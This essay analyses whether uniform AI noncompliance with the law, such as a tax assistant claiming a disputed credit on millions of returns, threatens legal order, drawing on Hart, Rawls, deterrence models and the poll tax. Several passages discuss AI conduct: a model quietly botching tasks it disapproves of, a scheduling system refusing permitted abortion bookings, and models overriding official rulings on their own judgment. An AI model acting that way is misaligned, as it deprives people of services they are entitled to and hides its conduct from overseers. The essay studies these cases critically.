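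*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was worth 1.41 independent votes, and its majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models was worth 3.83 votes, but its majority was right only 91.5% of the time. The mixed panel's variety didn't fully make up for the lower ability of some of its members.

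The model also uses one ρ for every pair of returns, although agreement between instances depends on their operators' instructions and on the legal question. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examines votes from 28 language models on four tasks and treats error correlation as dependent on the case.

The 1% chance is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. At 50%, the expected cost would be $2.5 billion, and with complete correlation the actual cost would be either nothing or $5 billion, with equal probability. The 1% also describes an official's uncertainty before the season starts. If ρ were 1, the first return to arrive would reveal what the assistant had done on all the others.

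## Could one model's noncompliance endanger a legal order?

A legal order's exposure to harm that grows faster than the number of violations depends on how much obedience it needs, and from whom.

### How much obedience a legal order needs

In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart set out two minimum conditions for a legal system to exist. Citizens must generally obey its valid rules, for any reason, including habit or fear. Officials must also accept a shared "rule of recognition", the standard by which they identify what counts as law, such as enactment by the legislature. They must treat this rule as a common standard and criticise colleagues who depart from it, not just go along with it out of fear.

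Ten million disputed tax claims barely affect either condition. The taxpayers still declare their wages and stop at red lights, and the assistant accepts the statute as law while disagreeing with the agency about its meaning. Hart distinguished disregard of one rule from general disregard of the system's rules. Only general disregard that was thorough and lasted long enough would mean the system had ceased to exist.

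That reply works if the policy affects only one tax credit. But an interpretive policy covers a whole kind of law, and a model that puts a statute's wording above agency guidance in tax cases may do the same with building permits, pensions and food labels. One training decision could then lead millions of people to depart from official readings of hundreds of provisions. Hart gave no figure for how much obedience is enough, so it is hard to say when disobeying many doubtful rules would become general disobedience. A model that still followed the much larger body of settled law would probably fall far short of that point.

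Hart's condition for officials could be easier to undermine, because it concerns far fewer people. If courts and benefit offices relied on one model, and that model stopped treating the rulings of higher courts as binding, a few thousand instances might do more damage to the legal order than 10 million noncompliant tax returns.

Hart described what a working legal order looks like, but he didn't explain what keeps people in it. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast offer an explanation based on what people expect of one another. They imagine two buyers who deal repeatedly with one seller. Each buyer has a private opinion about which of the seller's actions break their contract. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to trade for one period, and a boycott by one buyer costs the seller too little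 to deter a breach. A boycott by both would deter it, but boycotting is costly, so neither buyer will boycott unless she expects the other to join in.

The buyers can coordinate if a public institution classifies which actions are breaches, and if everyone knows that everyone else relies on its classifications. Hadfield and Weingast call this shared scheme a "common logic". Each buyer will sometimes disagree with it, but she will go along with it if it condemns enough of the conduct she wants to deter. Someone must also have the authority to settle ambiguities, as a court does today and as the Law Speaker did in medieval Iceland. Because each person has to predict what the others will predict, the scheme can tolerate much less uncertainty than any one person could. Hadfield and Weingast had already shown in *What is Law?* (2012) that such collective punishment could deter wrongdoing without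 a state.

On this account, a widely used model becomes dangerous if people start to rely on it instead of the common source. Suppose half the buyers in a large market relied on the courts to judge whether a seller had broken a contract, and half relied on an AI model that read contracts differently. A seller could then safely do anything that only one half condemned, and each failed boycott would make buyers less willing to join the next.

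The tax dispute is much milder than that. The agency's guidance was never the final authority on the statute, and Hadfield and Weingast's model requires an open process in which people can present their own arguments to whoever resolves ambiguities in the law. A taxpayer who discloses the claim and defends it in court is using that process. Ten million identical claims may also be easier to predict than the varied claims human preparers would file. The assistant would become a rival authority if it kept claiming the credit after the highest court rejected its reading.

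### Rawls's limit on the total

In section 57 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), reproduced in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, Rawls argues that if one minority has good grounds for civil disobedience, because it has long suffered a serious injustice and its normal appeals have failed, then any minority in the same position has equally good grounds. If many such groups acted together, they might cause serious disorder and damage a just constitution that each of them has a duty to support. Rawls assumed that beyond some level, disobedience would break down respect for the law. He also thought that the public could take in only so much protest before losing sight of the protesters' message.

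Rawls's ideal solution was an alliance in which the groups would regulate the overall level of dissent, so that each had a chance to act without their combined dissent exceeding the limit. He thought this would be difficult but not impossible. He noted that a rotation or lottery may be fair when people have equal claims to something indivisible, but he called such devices "completely unrealistic here". Rawls expected the situation to be unusual. He thought it often wise to presume that the groups' claims are equal, because an injured group is tempted to think its own claims as strong as any other's.

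An AI policy could exceed the limit on its own. Suppose a country can absorb 2 million acts of disobedience a year, and 20 groups of 200,000 people each have equally good grounds to disobey. The groups could agree that ten will act this year and ten the next. But if an AI policy produced 10 million acts a year, that would be five times the limit. Unless the policy was scaled back, no agreement could make room for the 20 groups, some of which might have suffered worse than the loss of a $500 credit. These figures are invented, since Rawls gave none and nobody seems to have measured such a limit.

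Rawls's reasoning therefore places the duty of restraint on the developer. The developer can also carry out that duty more easily, because it decides for every instance and doesn't have to negotiate with anyone. It could limit the policy to a small share of returns, and even choose them by the kind of lottery Rawls thought unrealistic for scattered minorities.

The tax claims may not do the damage that Rawls feared. He was writing about people who break the law openly to appeal to the majority's sense of justice. Many taxpayers who accept the assistant's draft may not know that the agency disagrees with it, and a dispute they don't know about is unlikely to weaken their respect for the law. But an honest assistant would tell them, and 10 million people would then learn in one filing season that software sometimes doesn't follow official guidance.

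Rawls also thought that tax laws were normally a poor target for civil disobedience, because reasonable people disagree about whether economic policies are just. He made an exception for taxes clearly designed to restrict a basic liberty. He didn't count test cases as civil disobedience, so an assistant that disobeyed a law only to get a court ruling would need less justification.

His theory applies only to nearly just societies, and even there he thought disobedience helped keep society stable if people used it with restraint. In *Disaggregating Political Authority*, the political theorist Robert Jubb argues that whether citizens may take the law into their own hands depends on what kinds of authority their political order has. A government with little claim to obedience would have little basis for objecting that an AI model's noncompliance had left no room for further dissent.

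### When violations exceed enforcement capacity

Rawls didn't explain how respect for law would break down. One possible mechanism is overloaded enforcement, which the public policy scholar Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer analysed in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009). Kleiman illustrates it with a classroom in a blog post for The Volokh Conspiracy, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009). A teacher with a well-behaved class can give her full attention to a boy who throws a spitball. In an unruly class she is busy breaking up a fight, so he gets away with it and the other children notice. The same teacher and children could settle into either pattern because of an accident at the start.

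Kleiman illustrates this with two people, Al and Bob, who care only about money. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the authorities can punish only one violation per round. If Al alone breaks the rule, he pays $15, so he would do better to obey. If both break it, each has a one-in-two chance of punishment and an expected cost of $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying. Al moves first and foresees that Bob will copy him, so they both break the rule. If the authorities could punish two violations per round, both men would obey.

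In the tax example, suppose the agency can examine 200,000 claims a year. It could examine all of the 100,000 or so claims that independent decisions would produce, but only 2% of 10 million uniform ones. More generally, if there are V claims and the agency picks C of them at random, the chance of examination is

q = C / V when V is larger than C, and 1 otherwise

Suppose also that the agency rejects every claim it examines, takes back the $500 and adds a $100 penalty. A claim is worth $500 − $600 × q on average to someone who thinks only about money.

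| Claims | Share the agency can examine | Average value of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | −$100 |
| 240,000 | 83% | $0 |
| 1 million | 20% | $380 |
| 10 million | 2% | $488 |

The tipping point is 240,000 claims. Independent decisions would practically never produce that many. In the two-step model with ρ = 0.01, the probability of passing the tipping point is about 9%. With complete correlation, the probability falls to 1%, but if the tipping point were passed, the number of claims would be about 42 times higher than it, and the agency would need a penalty of more than $24,500 to make a $500 claim lose money on average.

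An assistant with a principled policy would ignore these odds and claim the credit even if the agency examined every return. But human preparers could notice that 98% of the claims went through and start claiming the credit for 1 million clients of their own. If the company then withdrew its policy, the overload its model had caused would continue, because those 1 million claims would remain and the agency could examine only a fifth of them. Each claim would still be worth $380 on average.

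Other models of enforcement support this concern. Bekar and Carlaw (2022), in *A Dynamic Theory of Deterrence and Compliance*, assume that people judge their chance of being caught from recent violations and arrests, and find that this can produce waves of high and low crime. Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, show that a regulator with a limited budget can credibly threaten harsh sanctions only while there are few violators. If firms sometimes break rules by mistake, an unlucky run of mistakes can tip the economy into low compliance. Firms that rely on one AI model could easily all make the same mistake at once, which would seldom happen among many firms deciding separately.

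All of this assumes that people obey mainly because they fear punishment, and the evidence for that is weak. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the social psychologist Tom Tyler (2024) argues that the perceived risk of punishment explains only a small part of compliance. If he is right, most human preparers would keep following the guidance even after seeing that the agency could examine only one claim in 50, and the feedback would be much weaker than the table suggests.

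Enforcement capacity also need not stay at 200,000, because an agency with its own AI agents might be able to examine every return. Kolt expects that such agents could for the first time make "perfect enforcement" possible, with authorities detecting and penalising even the smallest violations. He sees this as a danger in itself, because it could suppress civil disobedience and punish people before they could challenge a law in court. Solving the capacity problem this way would also remove much of the leeway people now have to test doubtful laws.

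Kleiman suggests a remedy that needs no extra capacity. The authorities could announce that if both men break the rule, they will punish Al. Al then obeys, and Bob obeys too because he would be certain to be punished if he broke the rule alone. In the tax example, the agency could pursue the assistant's developer first. One company is much easier to find than 10 million taxpayers, and a single order might stop all further claims if the correction reached every instance. Nyborg and Telle found that warnings make an accidental slide into low compliance much less likely, and here one warning to the developer before the filing season might be enough. Correlated noncompliance may therefore be easier to stop than a popular movement of the same size.

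This advantage largely disappears if the developer has released the model's weights openly. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Those copies may still share the original reading of the law, even though nobody can change it for all of them. The authorities could pursue the businesses that run the model, but there might be thousands. An order would also achieve little against a developer in a country that refused to enforce it.

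Even a developer that authorities can reach may be hard to control. Kolt points out that companies may be reluctant to build agents that authorities can disable or restrict, because it could cost them business. He also doubts that people could always disable agents more capable than themselves, or that such agents would respond to threats as people and corporations do. These two doubts apply more to future systems than to a tax assistant.

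### The British poll tax

Millions of people overloaded the enforcement of Britain's poll tax. Margaret Thatcher's government introduced the tax, officially called the community charge, in Scotland in April 1989 and in England and Wales a year later. It replaced a local tax based on property values with a flat charge on nearly every adult, so a cleaner and a millionaire in the same area owed the same amount. Opponents organised a mass campaign with the slogan "Don't Register, Don't Pay, Don't Collect".

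According to figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1992), courts in England and Wales had issued about 11 million summonses for non-payment by the end of 1991. They made about 8.1 million liability orders, which confirmed that a person owed the tax. Some people appear in these totals more than once because they failed to pay in more than one year. Public Interest Law Centre's *Couldn't Pay, Wouldn't Pay, Didn't Pay* (2020), which is sympathetic to the non-payers, puts the total at 25 million extra cases by September 1993, in magistrates' courts that normally handled about 2 million a year. As its title suggests, not everyone who failed to pay was acting on principle.

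The courts coped by handling the cases in bulk. An earlier parliamentary answer, in Hansard (1991), reports 5.7 million liability orders from 23,456 hours of sittings, or about one every 15 seconds. The defendant was absent from 4.2 million of the hearings, according to Statewatch's *UK: Poll tax - millions before the courts*. Magistrates rarely imposed the heaviest sanction, issuing 2,788 warrants committing people to prison by September 1991, or about one for every 2,000 liability orders.

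The government announced in 1991 that it would abolish the tax, and in 1993 it replaced it with the council tax, which is again based on property values. Thatcher's successor, John Major, called the poll tax "uncollectible" in a letter that the government archives released in 2017.

In *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, the economists Besley, Jensen and Persson later measured how long the effects lasted, using 30 years of data from 346 local councils in England and Wales. Before the poll tax, councils failed to collect just under 3% of what people owed, on average. That share rose to between 10% and 15% under the poll tax and was still 6.3% in the first two years of the council tax. It took roughly ten years to return to normal.

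Besley and colleagues explain the slow recovery by social norms. In their model, people worry about their reputation if others find out that they evaded a tax, but the stigma is weaker when more people evaded it the year before. After a temporary shock, evasion in year t is

Evasion = normal level + initial jump × αᵗ

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly last year's evasion by others affects this year's. If α were 0.8, for example, about a tenth of the initial jump would remain after ten years.

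The pattern across councils fits this explanation. Councils where evasion rose most under the poll tax had looked much like the others in the 1980s, but then had significantly more evasion until 2002. Both groups were equally quick to take non-payers to court, so differences in enforcement don't seem to account for the gap. Besley and colleagues accept they can't rule out every other explanation.

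These results make Tyler's work less reassuring. People may pay their taxes mainly for reasons other than fear, but those reasons can weaken when people see others not paying. *Norms of tax compliance* (Besley, Jensen and Persson, 2015), a shorter account of the research, also reports that tougher enforcement reduced evasion more in councils where evasion was already low. If the same holds elsewhere, an agency that waits until noncompliance is widespread will get less from each extra examiner.

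The poll tax is better evidence of a legal order correcting a bad law than of one failing. By Hart's standard, Britain's legal system was never close to collapse. Judges and council officials kept applying the law, and Parliament replaced the tax through ordinary legislation. The disobedience also doesn't seem to have spread far, since evasion of local business taxes followed the same course in councils with high poll tax evasion as in those with low. Besley and colleagues conclude that the British system "proved robust".

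The correction was expensive, however. It lost the government an estimated £3.94 billion to £5.46 billion in revenue, in 2009 prices, and about half of the loss came after the tax had been abolished. Major's reason for repeal, that the tax was "uncollectible", is also troubling because it concerns whether the state could collect the tax, not whether the tax was fair. Enough people refusing to pay could defeat a fair tax in the same way.

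Politicians could infer from the non-payment that millions of voters objected to the poll tax. Ten million identical tax claims would be just as hard to process, but they might reflect only one company's reading of a statute. But taxpayers who simply accepted their software's suggestion may be less likely to get used to disobeying, so compliance might recover faster once the company changed the policy.

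### Reversing identical violations

The magistrates could make an order every 15 seconds because nearly every case raised the same simple question. Ten million uniform tax claims would be even easier to handle. Once a court had rejected the taxpayers' reading, the agency could search its records for everyone who had claimed the credit without an employer's order and disallow all their claims together. The 2% figure is based on an official examining each return separately, which wouldn't be necessary if the returns were alike.

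With real returns, the agency would have to review some cases individually, because some customers would have taken courses unrelated to their occupation and others would have lost the employer's letter that entitled them to the credit on any reading of the law. It would also have to recover $500 each from people who might already have spent it, and the poll tax shows how far collections can fall short of what people are ordered to pay. Deducting the amount from future refunds, or making the company pay, would reduce that shortfall.

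Some violations can't be reversed. Suppose it were unclear whether the law required hospitals to get patients' consent before sharing their medical records with outside companies, and a model that managed records for many hospitals concluded that it didn't. A court could order the companies to delete their copies, but it couldn't make anyone forget what they had read. The patients would be innocent third parties, and Rawls thought any justification of disobedience had to make some allowance for injuries to such people. If hospitals interpreted the law separately, the first complaint might reach a court while most of them were still asking for consent, but instances that shared one reading could send out millions of records before any patient complained.

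## Do the reasons for tolerating individual dissent apply to a model's policy?

Suppose the tax agency took the assistant's developer to court over the 10 million claims, and the company asked for the leniency Dworkin wanted for draft resisters. It might argue that the statute was doubtful, that it had acted in good faith, and that the courts would learn something from the dispute. All of that might be true, but the case for tolerating individual dissenters also relies on facts about individuals. Acting against conscience injures a person, a few dissenters do society little harm, they usually act openly and accept the penalty, and each has only one voice in a dispute about the law. Not all of these facts hold for a policy that one company trains into a model.

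### Whose conscience is it?

Forcing people to act against a deep conviction harms them even if the conviction is mistaken. If the army makes a pacifist carry a rifle, he may never forgive himself, and many countries excuse pacifists for that reason. This argument can defend the tax assistant only if following the agency's reading would violate someone's conscience. That someone could be the model, its developer or its users.

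It is unsettled whether an AI model has convictions in the relevant sense. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues report that most participants favoured some form of interpretivism about AI mental states, which attributes to a system whatever intentions best explain and predict its behaviour. An interpretivist could say that the assistant intended to claim the credit and believes the agency has misread the statute. That might be enough for a court deciding whether a violation was deliberate, but it doesn't establish that leaving the credit out would hurt the assistant the way carrying a rifle hurts the pacifist.

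Even if it did, the developer's training produced the conviction and could have produced a different one. If trained convictions justified exemptions from the law, a company could avoid an inconvenient rule by training a model to object to it. Some workshop participants also worried that treating AI systems as legal actors, with duties of their own, would deflect attention from the developers. Describing the 10 million claims as the model's dissent could have the same effect.

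The developer is a company, but its staff may sincerely think the agency is wrong. An engineer who conscientiously objects to the guidance can follow her own view on her own tax return, and forbidding her to apply that view to 10 million other people's returns doesn't violate her conscience.

Users have the strongest case for leniency. A taxpayer who reads the guidance, decides that it is mistaken and tells the assistant to claim the credit is doing what Dworkin's dissenters did, and deserves the same leniency as someone who fills in the form by hand. If 200,000 of the 10 million customers did this, the argument from conscience would cover their returns but not those of the other 9.8 million, who merely accepted a draft. Respect for conscience therefore gives a developer a reason to let users decide whether to claim the credit, but it doesn't justify deciding for them.

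### Companies that break the law

Companies were testing legal limits long before they had AI models. The legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman has studied the practice, and a summary of her work (Pollman 2018) cites examples from Uber to marijuana businesses that some American states permit but federal law forbids. She writes that corporate law discourages lawbreaking. A company can obtain a charter only for a lawful purpose, and directors who knowingly break the law lose the protection of the business judgment rule, under which courts normally defer to their decisions.

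According to Pollman's *Corporate Disobedience* (2019), corporate law conveys the principle that companies should try to change the law through established, lawful democratic processes. But she finds that directors' duties to their company are a poor way to police disobedience, and she lists several features that might make one case better or worse than another. Ripken's *Corporate Civil Disobedience* (2024) is more sympathetic to companies that disobey. She argues that they can break a law conscientiously to oppose a bad rule, and that their resistance, despite its costs and risks, can be useful in a democracy that values dissenting voices.

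Ripken's argument gives the tax company some standing to dissent, so the lack of a human conscience may not be decisive. But the company would be dissenting through its customers' tax returns. Passengers of an unlicensed taxi service know they are riding in a private car, and the driver knows he has no taxi licence, but a customer of the assistant may not know that their return takes a position on a disputed statute. The company could instead express the same dissent by publishing its legal argument or by claiming a disputed credit on its own return.

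The profit motive also makes a company's sincerity harder to judge than that of a draft resister, who risks prison and gains no money.

### Openness and the penalty

Most accounts of civil disobedience expect dissenters to break the law openly and accept their punishment, according to *Uncivil Obedience*, a law review article about people who protest by following rules to excess. Openness lets the authorities and the public answer the dissenter. Accepting the penalty is some evidence of sincerity, and the prospect of a penalty discourages people who don't care much about the issue.

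A developer could be more open than any individual dissenter, and could give the government more notice than a draft resister could. Before the filing season began, it could publish the assistant's reading of the statute, the reasons for it and the number of claims to expect, which would give the agency months to respond. It could also attach a disclosure to every return.

This kind of openness requires the developer to know what its model is doing. A model trained to have ethical doubts about some kinds of task might do those tasks badly without saying so. Even if its doubts are sound, this isn't civil disobedience, because nobody can answer an objection they haven't heard. A clerk who quietly botches tasks he disapproves of affects one office, but a popular model that does the same could affect every organisation that gives it similar work.

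Punishment is harder to reproduce because the assistant can't pay a fine or go to prison. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an AI agent without built-in legal limits would lack the fear of personal liability, one of the strongest restraints on human lawbreaking. Its main reason to obey would be to keep its principal out of trouble.

In the tax example, the customers would face the penalty, although the company had made the decision. If the agency examined 200,000 claims, those taxpayers would each have to repay the $500 and pay a $100 fine, while the other 98% of claimants would pay nothing. The company could promise to cover the fines, which would cost it $20 million, a small amount compared with the up to $5 billion the policy had brought its customers. That promise would also remove any remaining reason for an indifferent taxpayer to leave the credit out. A promise to pay the fine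 on every claim if the company lost in court would be more convincing, since it would put $1 billion at risk.

So a policy can meet the requirement of openness, perhaps better than a person can. But it needs special arrangements to ensure that whoever decides to break the law also bears the consequences. Pollman's doubts about directors' duties suggest that existing corporate law may not provide those arrangements.

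### An equal say

When reasonable people disagree about a law, each citizen in a democracy should have roughly the same say in settling it. A commuter who rides her scooter through the park adds one person's opinion, but a few employees who decide how a tax assistant reads statutes can apply theirs to 10 million returns.

O'Keefe and colleagues raise a related concern about developers who choose their models' ethical values themselves. They think people of any political persuasion should be uneasy about so small a group choosing values for everyone. Their example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 responded to requests for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 with racially diverse images, after the company had tried to make its results more varied. Critics took this as evidence that AI products reflected their makers' politics. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to constrain AI agents by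 law, because representatives enact it, independent judges interpret it and there are accepted procedures for resolving disputes about it.

That answer is persuasive where the law is clear. If a statute plainly forbids something, a developer who trains a model to refuse is applying a public decision. But the tax statute can reasonably be read in two ways, and the courts haven't chosen between them. The developer has to prefer one reading, or at least a method for reaching one, so the problem of unequal influence remains.

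The company might reply that its customers chose the product, but they probably chose it for its price and the size of its refunds, which doesn't amount to endorsing the way it interprets tax law. A better reply is that influence over the law has never been equal, since the author of a standard tax manual can also shape thousands of returns. But human preparers can disagree with the manual, and some will, whereas an instance has no judgment separate from the training that produced its reading.

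The agency also imposes a few officials' reading on everyone, but the legislature gave it that job and can take it away, and a court can overrule it. If courts could review the company's policy as easily, and the company had to change it when it lost, the objection from equality would be much weaker. It wouldn't disappear, because the company would still choose the reading that applied until a court ruled.

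### "What if everyone did that?"

A driver who rolls slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction can answer the question "What if everyone did that?" by saying that everyone won't, and that her decision has almost no effect on what other drivers do. Rare dissent does little harm only if that answer is true. A developer can't give the same answer about a model's policy, because every car or computer running the policy will do the same thing.

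For example, Tesla programmed the test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software to pass through some all-way stop signs without stopping. Cars did this only below 5.6 miles per hour, on roads with speed limits of 30 or less, when visibility was adequate and they detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do the same in worse conditions, and police often ignore it. After two meetings with the US road safety regulator in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the feature with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

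If each of those cars had rolled through two stop signs a day, a single design choice would have produced about 39 million violations a year. That number alone doesn't explain the recall, since human drivers in the United States surely commit far more. The regulator could tolerate the human violations without deciding that they were acceptable, but once a manufacturer had written the conduct into software, the regulator had to accept or reject it as a design.

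In *The Gap*, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander (1991) describes an authority that publishes a strict rule, such as "stop at every stop sign", but keeps an unpublished rule for its own officials, such as "don't punish drivers who had a good reason not to stop". The combination may work better than either rule alone, because drivers who can't count on leniency will usually stop. Tesla's software in effect turned leniency toward some drivers into an instruction for all its participating cars, and an authority can't keep that leniency unpublished once an engineer has turned it into a list of conditions.

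In Tesla's defense, a fleet that halts completely at every sign may apply the law more strictly than anyone intended. O'Keefe and colleagues compare automated compliance to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they approve of, including traffic laws. They add that automatic monitoring could make seldom-enforced privacy rules apply more aggressively than legislators ever expected. Like uniform disobedience, uniform obedience can therefore change the law in practice.

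The remedy, however, is to change the published rule. If rolling through an empty junction is safe, a legislature can permit it, as Idaho did in 1982 when it allowed cyclists to treat stop signs as yield signs. Human drivers would then have the same permission as Tesla's cars, and the public could debate the change first.

The Tesla case is good evidence that authorities won't necessarily tolerate in a design what they tolerate in individuals, but it doesn't show that they would reject a design based on a reasonable reading of an unclear rule. Nobody seriously disputed what a stop sign required, and the regulator acted because of the risk of crashes, not because Tesla had shown disrespect for the law.

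### When there is nowhere else to go

Uniformity can also make a decision objectionable because of how it affects the people subject to it. Philosophers have made this argument about software that screens job applicants. Suppose one employer rejects people because of the colour of their shoelaces. This is foolish, but it may not wrong the applicants, who can apply elsewhere and have no general right that an employer pursue its own interests efficiently. If most employers use software with the same quirk, the same people are rejected repeatedly. On this argument, the repetition creates the wrong, because it shuts people out of a whole area of life without the justification that such exclusion requires.

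The same reasoning applies to readings of the law. Suppose it were unclear whether a housing statute allowed landlords to refuse tenants who were paid irregularly, such as actors and farm workers. If landlords decided for themselves, an actor refused by one could try another. But if most of them used an AI letting agent that read the statute as allowing refusal, she might find no home in the city. Each refusal would rest on a defensible reading, but so would the opposite decision, and the need to choose one reading is a weak reason for shutting someone out of a whole market.

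The strength of this objection depends on how important the opportunity is and how many alternatives remain, so it is weak against an assistant that claims $500 for its customers. It also applies to policies that follow the official reading. If the housing authority had wrongly told landlords that they could refuse irregular earners, a perfectly obedient letting agent would have shut the actor out just as completely. A few landlords who disagreed with the authority would have given her somewhere to live.

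The philosophers propose breaking up the repetition, for instance by choosing at random among several equally good screening models for each decision. In law this has a disadvantage, since courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, and an actor might reasonably resent losing a flat because of a random choice between two interpretations. But while a law remains unclear, human landlords would treat her inconsistently anyway, so a mixture of readings may be the lesser evil until a court chooses one.

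### The developer's two positions

A developer that thinks the agency has misread the tax statute is a subject of the law who disagrees with an authority. The developer is also an authority, because it makes the rules its instances follow. These two positions can support opposite conclusions about the same act.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1992) argued in *The Questions of Authority* that a subject can have good reason to disobey a rule that its maker has good reason to enforce. He imagines a parent who tells her child to go to bed at nine. The child wants to stay up until ten to help a friend with homework, and even after taking his parent's greater experience into account, he concludes that he ought to disobey. His parent is equally sure that the friend will gain little and that this exception will lead to less justified ones. If the child may act on his best judgment, the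 parent may also act on hers and enforce the bedtime.

Schauer illustrates the rule-maker's problem with an example in which the law forbids officials to do something in 1,000 cases, and ideally they would override it in 40 of them. If the law let officials decide, they would override it in 100 cases, only 30 of which would be among the 40. They would make 70 unjustified overrides and miss 10 justified ones, for a total of 80 mistakes. A penalty severe enough to deter every override would produce only 40 mistakes, because officials would miss all 40 justified overrides but make no unjustified ones. If every mistake is equally bad, the penalty is better.

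Under that assumption, allowing overrides is better than banning them only when more than half of them are right, because a correct override removes a mistake and an incorrect one adds one. A model might not meet that standard on doubtful laws. On appeals that had divided the judges, the three older models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested matched the court's decision only about half the time. Current models may do better, and a developer could also limit overrides to cases in which the model is very confident.

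The developer of an AI model can also find out in advance which official readings the model would depart from, and have people review those departures before any instance acts. Suppose Schauer's 1,000 cases are 1,000 official readings of different provisions, and the model would depart from 100 of them, again with only 30 departures justified. Independent lawyers review the 100 and veto 60 of the 70 unjustified departures, along with 5 of the justified ones.

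| Policy | Unjustified departures | Missed departures | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| The model never departs | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| The model departs only after review | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The figures for the review are invented, but Schauer also thought that some intermediate degree of reluctance might produce fewer mistakes than a complete ban. Uniformity helps because one review covers every instance, whereas no government could ask 10 million taxpayers in advance which laws they planned to break. But uniformity also means that each of the 10 remaining unjustified departures would occur wherever its provision applied, so counting mistakes by provision understates the harm when a provision is widely used.

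Telling the model to depart from an official reading whenever that is best, all things considered, would achieve almost nothing, as Alexander explains. "Follow this rule unless the reasons for following it are outweighed" leaves the subject to decide every case from scratch, as if there were no rule. He adds that rule-makers, though also fallible, may judge better than their subjects because they have more expertise or better conditions in which to decide. A developer with months to consult lawyers is in a better position to judge than an instance in the middle of a conversation with a customer who badly wants a refund.

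A presumption would be more useful. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), Schauer describes rules that a decision-maker follows unless there is a very strong reason not to. The decision-maker takes a quick look for such reasons rather than searching for them in every case, and stops only if one is obvious. An assistant working this way would follow the tax agency's guidance even if it thought the taxpayers had a slightly better argument. It would depart from the agency's reading only if that reading was plainly indefensible or seriously harmful.

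The presumption would still cause some mistakes, when the reasons for departing were better than the reasons for complying but not strong enough to overcome it. Alexander thinks no plausible legal system can avoid this gap between what its rules should require and what people should do. He accepts the uncomfortable result that it may be right to "punish ourselves for breaking morally good rules for morally good reasons". A developer would do the equivalent by training out a disposition that had led a model to the right answer in one case, because the same disposition would lead other instances to wrong answers.

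Schauer's essay also gives a reason to allow models more freedom. He warns legal theorists not to confuse what they would do as judges, if all judges were like them, with the rules they would want for the varied and imperfect judges who exist. Strict rules protect the public from weaker judges. A developer's instances are alike, so an able model doesn't need rules that guard against less able instances. But the instances also share any blind spot, so a second instance won't notice it.

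The tax agency and the courts are in the rule-maker's position too. They might agree afterward that the company had read the statute correctly and still want to discourage the next company from trying. Schauer thought American society treated officials in roughly this way. It punished disobedience lightly, if at all, when it turned out to be justified, and more heavily when it didn't, so an official had to be quite sure before breaking the law. The same approach would suit developers, who can afford legal advice and have time to take it. It would deter a company from acting on a weak legal argument without stopping it from acting on a strong one.

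### Refusing to take part

A model can also dissent by declining to help. People generally tolerate refusal more readily than active lawbreaking, because it usually leaves others free to act. A pacifist who refuses to drive an army truck, unlike one who cuts its brake lines, leaves the army able to use it, but only if another driver is available.

Italy's 1978 abortion law allows health workers to refuse to perform abortions on grounds of conscience, unless the woman's life is in imminent danger. These refusals are lawful, so they aren't noncompliance. Health workers make them separately, but together they can prevent women from using a service that the same law guarantees. According to the health ministry, about 60% of gynaecologists were objectors in 2022, down from about 70% in 2013. In Sicily, the share was above 80% in 2022.

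The European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors compliance with a Council of Europe treaty, decided two complaints against Italy, in 2013 and 2015, about access to abortion when medical staff object to taking part. Both times it found that Italy had violated the right to health. Some hospitals had too few willing staff, or none, and women had to travel to other regions or abroad, even though delay matters in an abortion. The committee faulted the authorities for failing to organise the service around the objectors, and did not condemn the objectors. In the second case it also found that doctors who performed abortions had suffered discrimination at work.

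Italy's health ministry has argued that the country has enough doctors willing to perform abortions, since each performs only about one a week on average. That doesn't help a woman whose local hospital has no willing doctor, but it suggests that better organisation could solve much of the problem. About 40% of gynaecologists don't object, so a hospital without a willing doctor can recruit one.

A model's refusal could remove that option. Suppose every hospital in a region scheduled operations with the same AI system, and it declined to schedule abortions. Doctors willing to perform them would be available, but patients wouldn't be booked with them. Switching to another instance wouldn't help, because all of them would refuse. The hospitals would have to change their software or go back to scheduling by hand, and the harm would depend on how long that took. Refusal is therefore easier to tolerate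 than action only when someone else can do the work promptly.

### Refusing illegal orders from a government

In government, it can be an advantage that every instance refuses. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that anyone seizing power unlawfully needs the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, some of whom may refuse. A government that replaced this diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce with obedient AI agents would lose a safeguard against tyranny. If the agents all refused illegal orders, a ruler who wanted to break the law could no longer get around a refusal by replacing one official with another.

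O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a prison to show why an AI agent's refusal has to come before the harm. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save his sight, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop it as punishment for disrespect. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden for damages, which the state would probably pay. If an AI agent were the warden, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, since the relevant statute covers only "persons" and the state itself may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the law should bar AI agents from certain government jobs unless tests show that they follow the law rigorously.

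An agent that refuses a plainly illegal order is enforcing a limit that the law already places on the government, not dissenting in Dworkin's sense. Uniform refusal makes that limit more reliable. Training a model not to forge medical notes raises few of the usual worries about a private company's opinion, because the company isn't relying on its own opinion.

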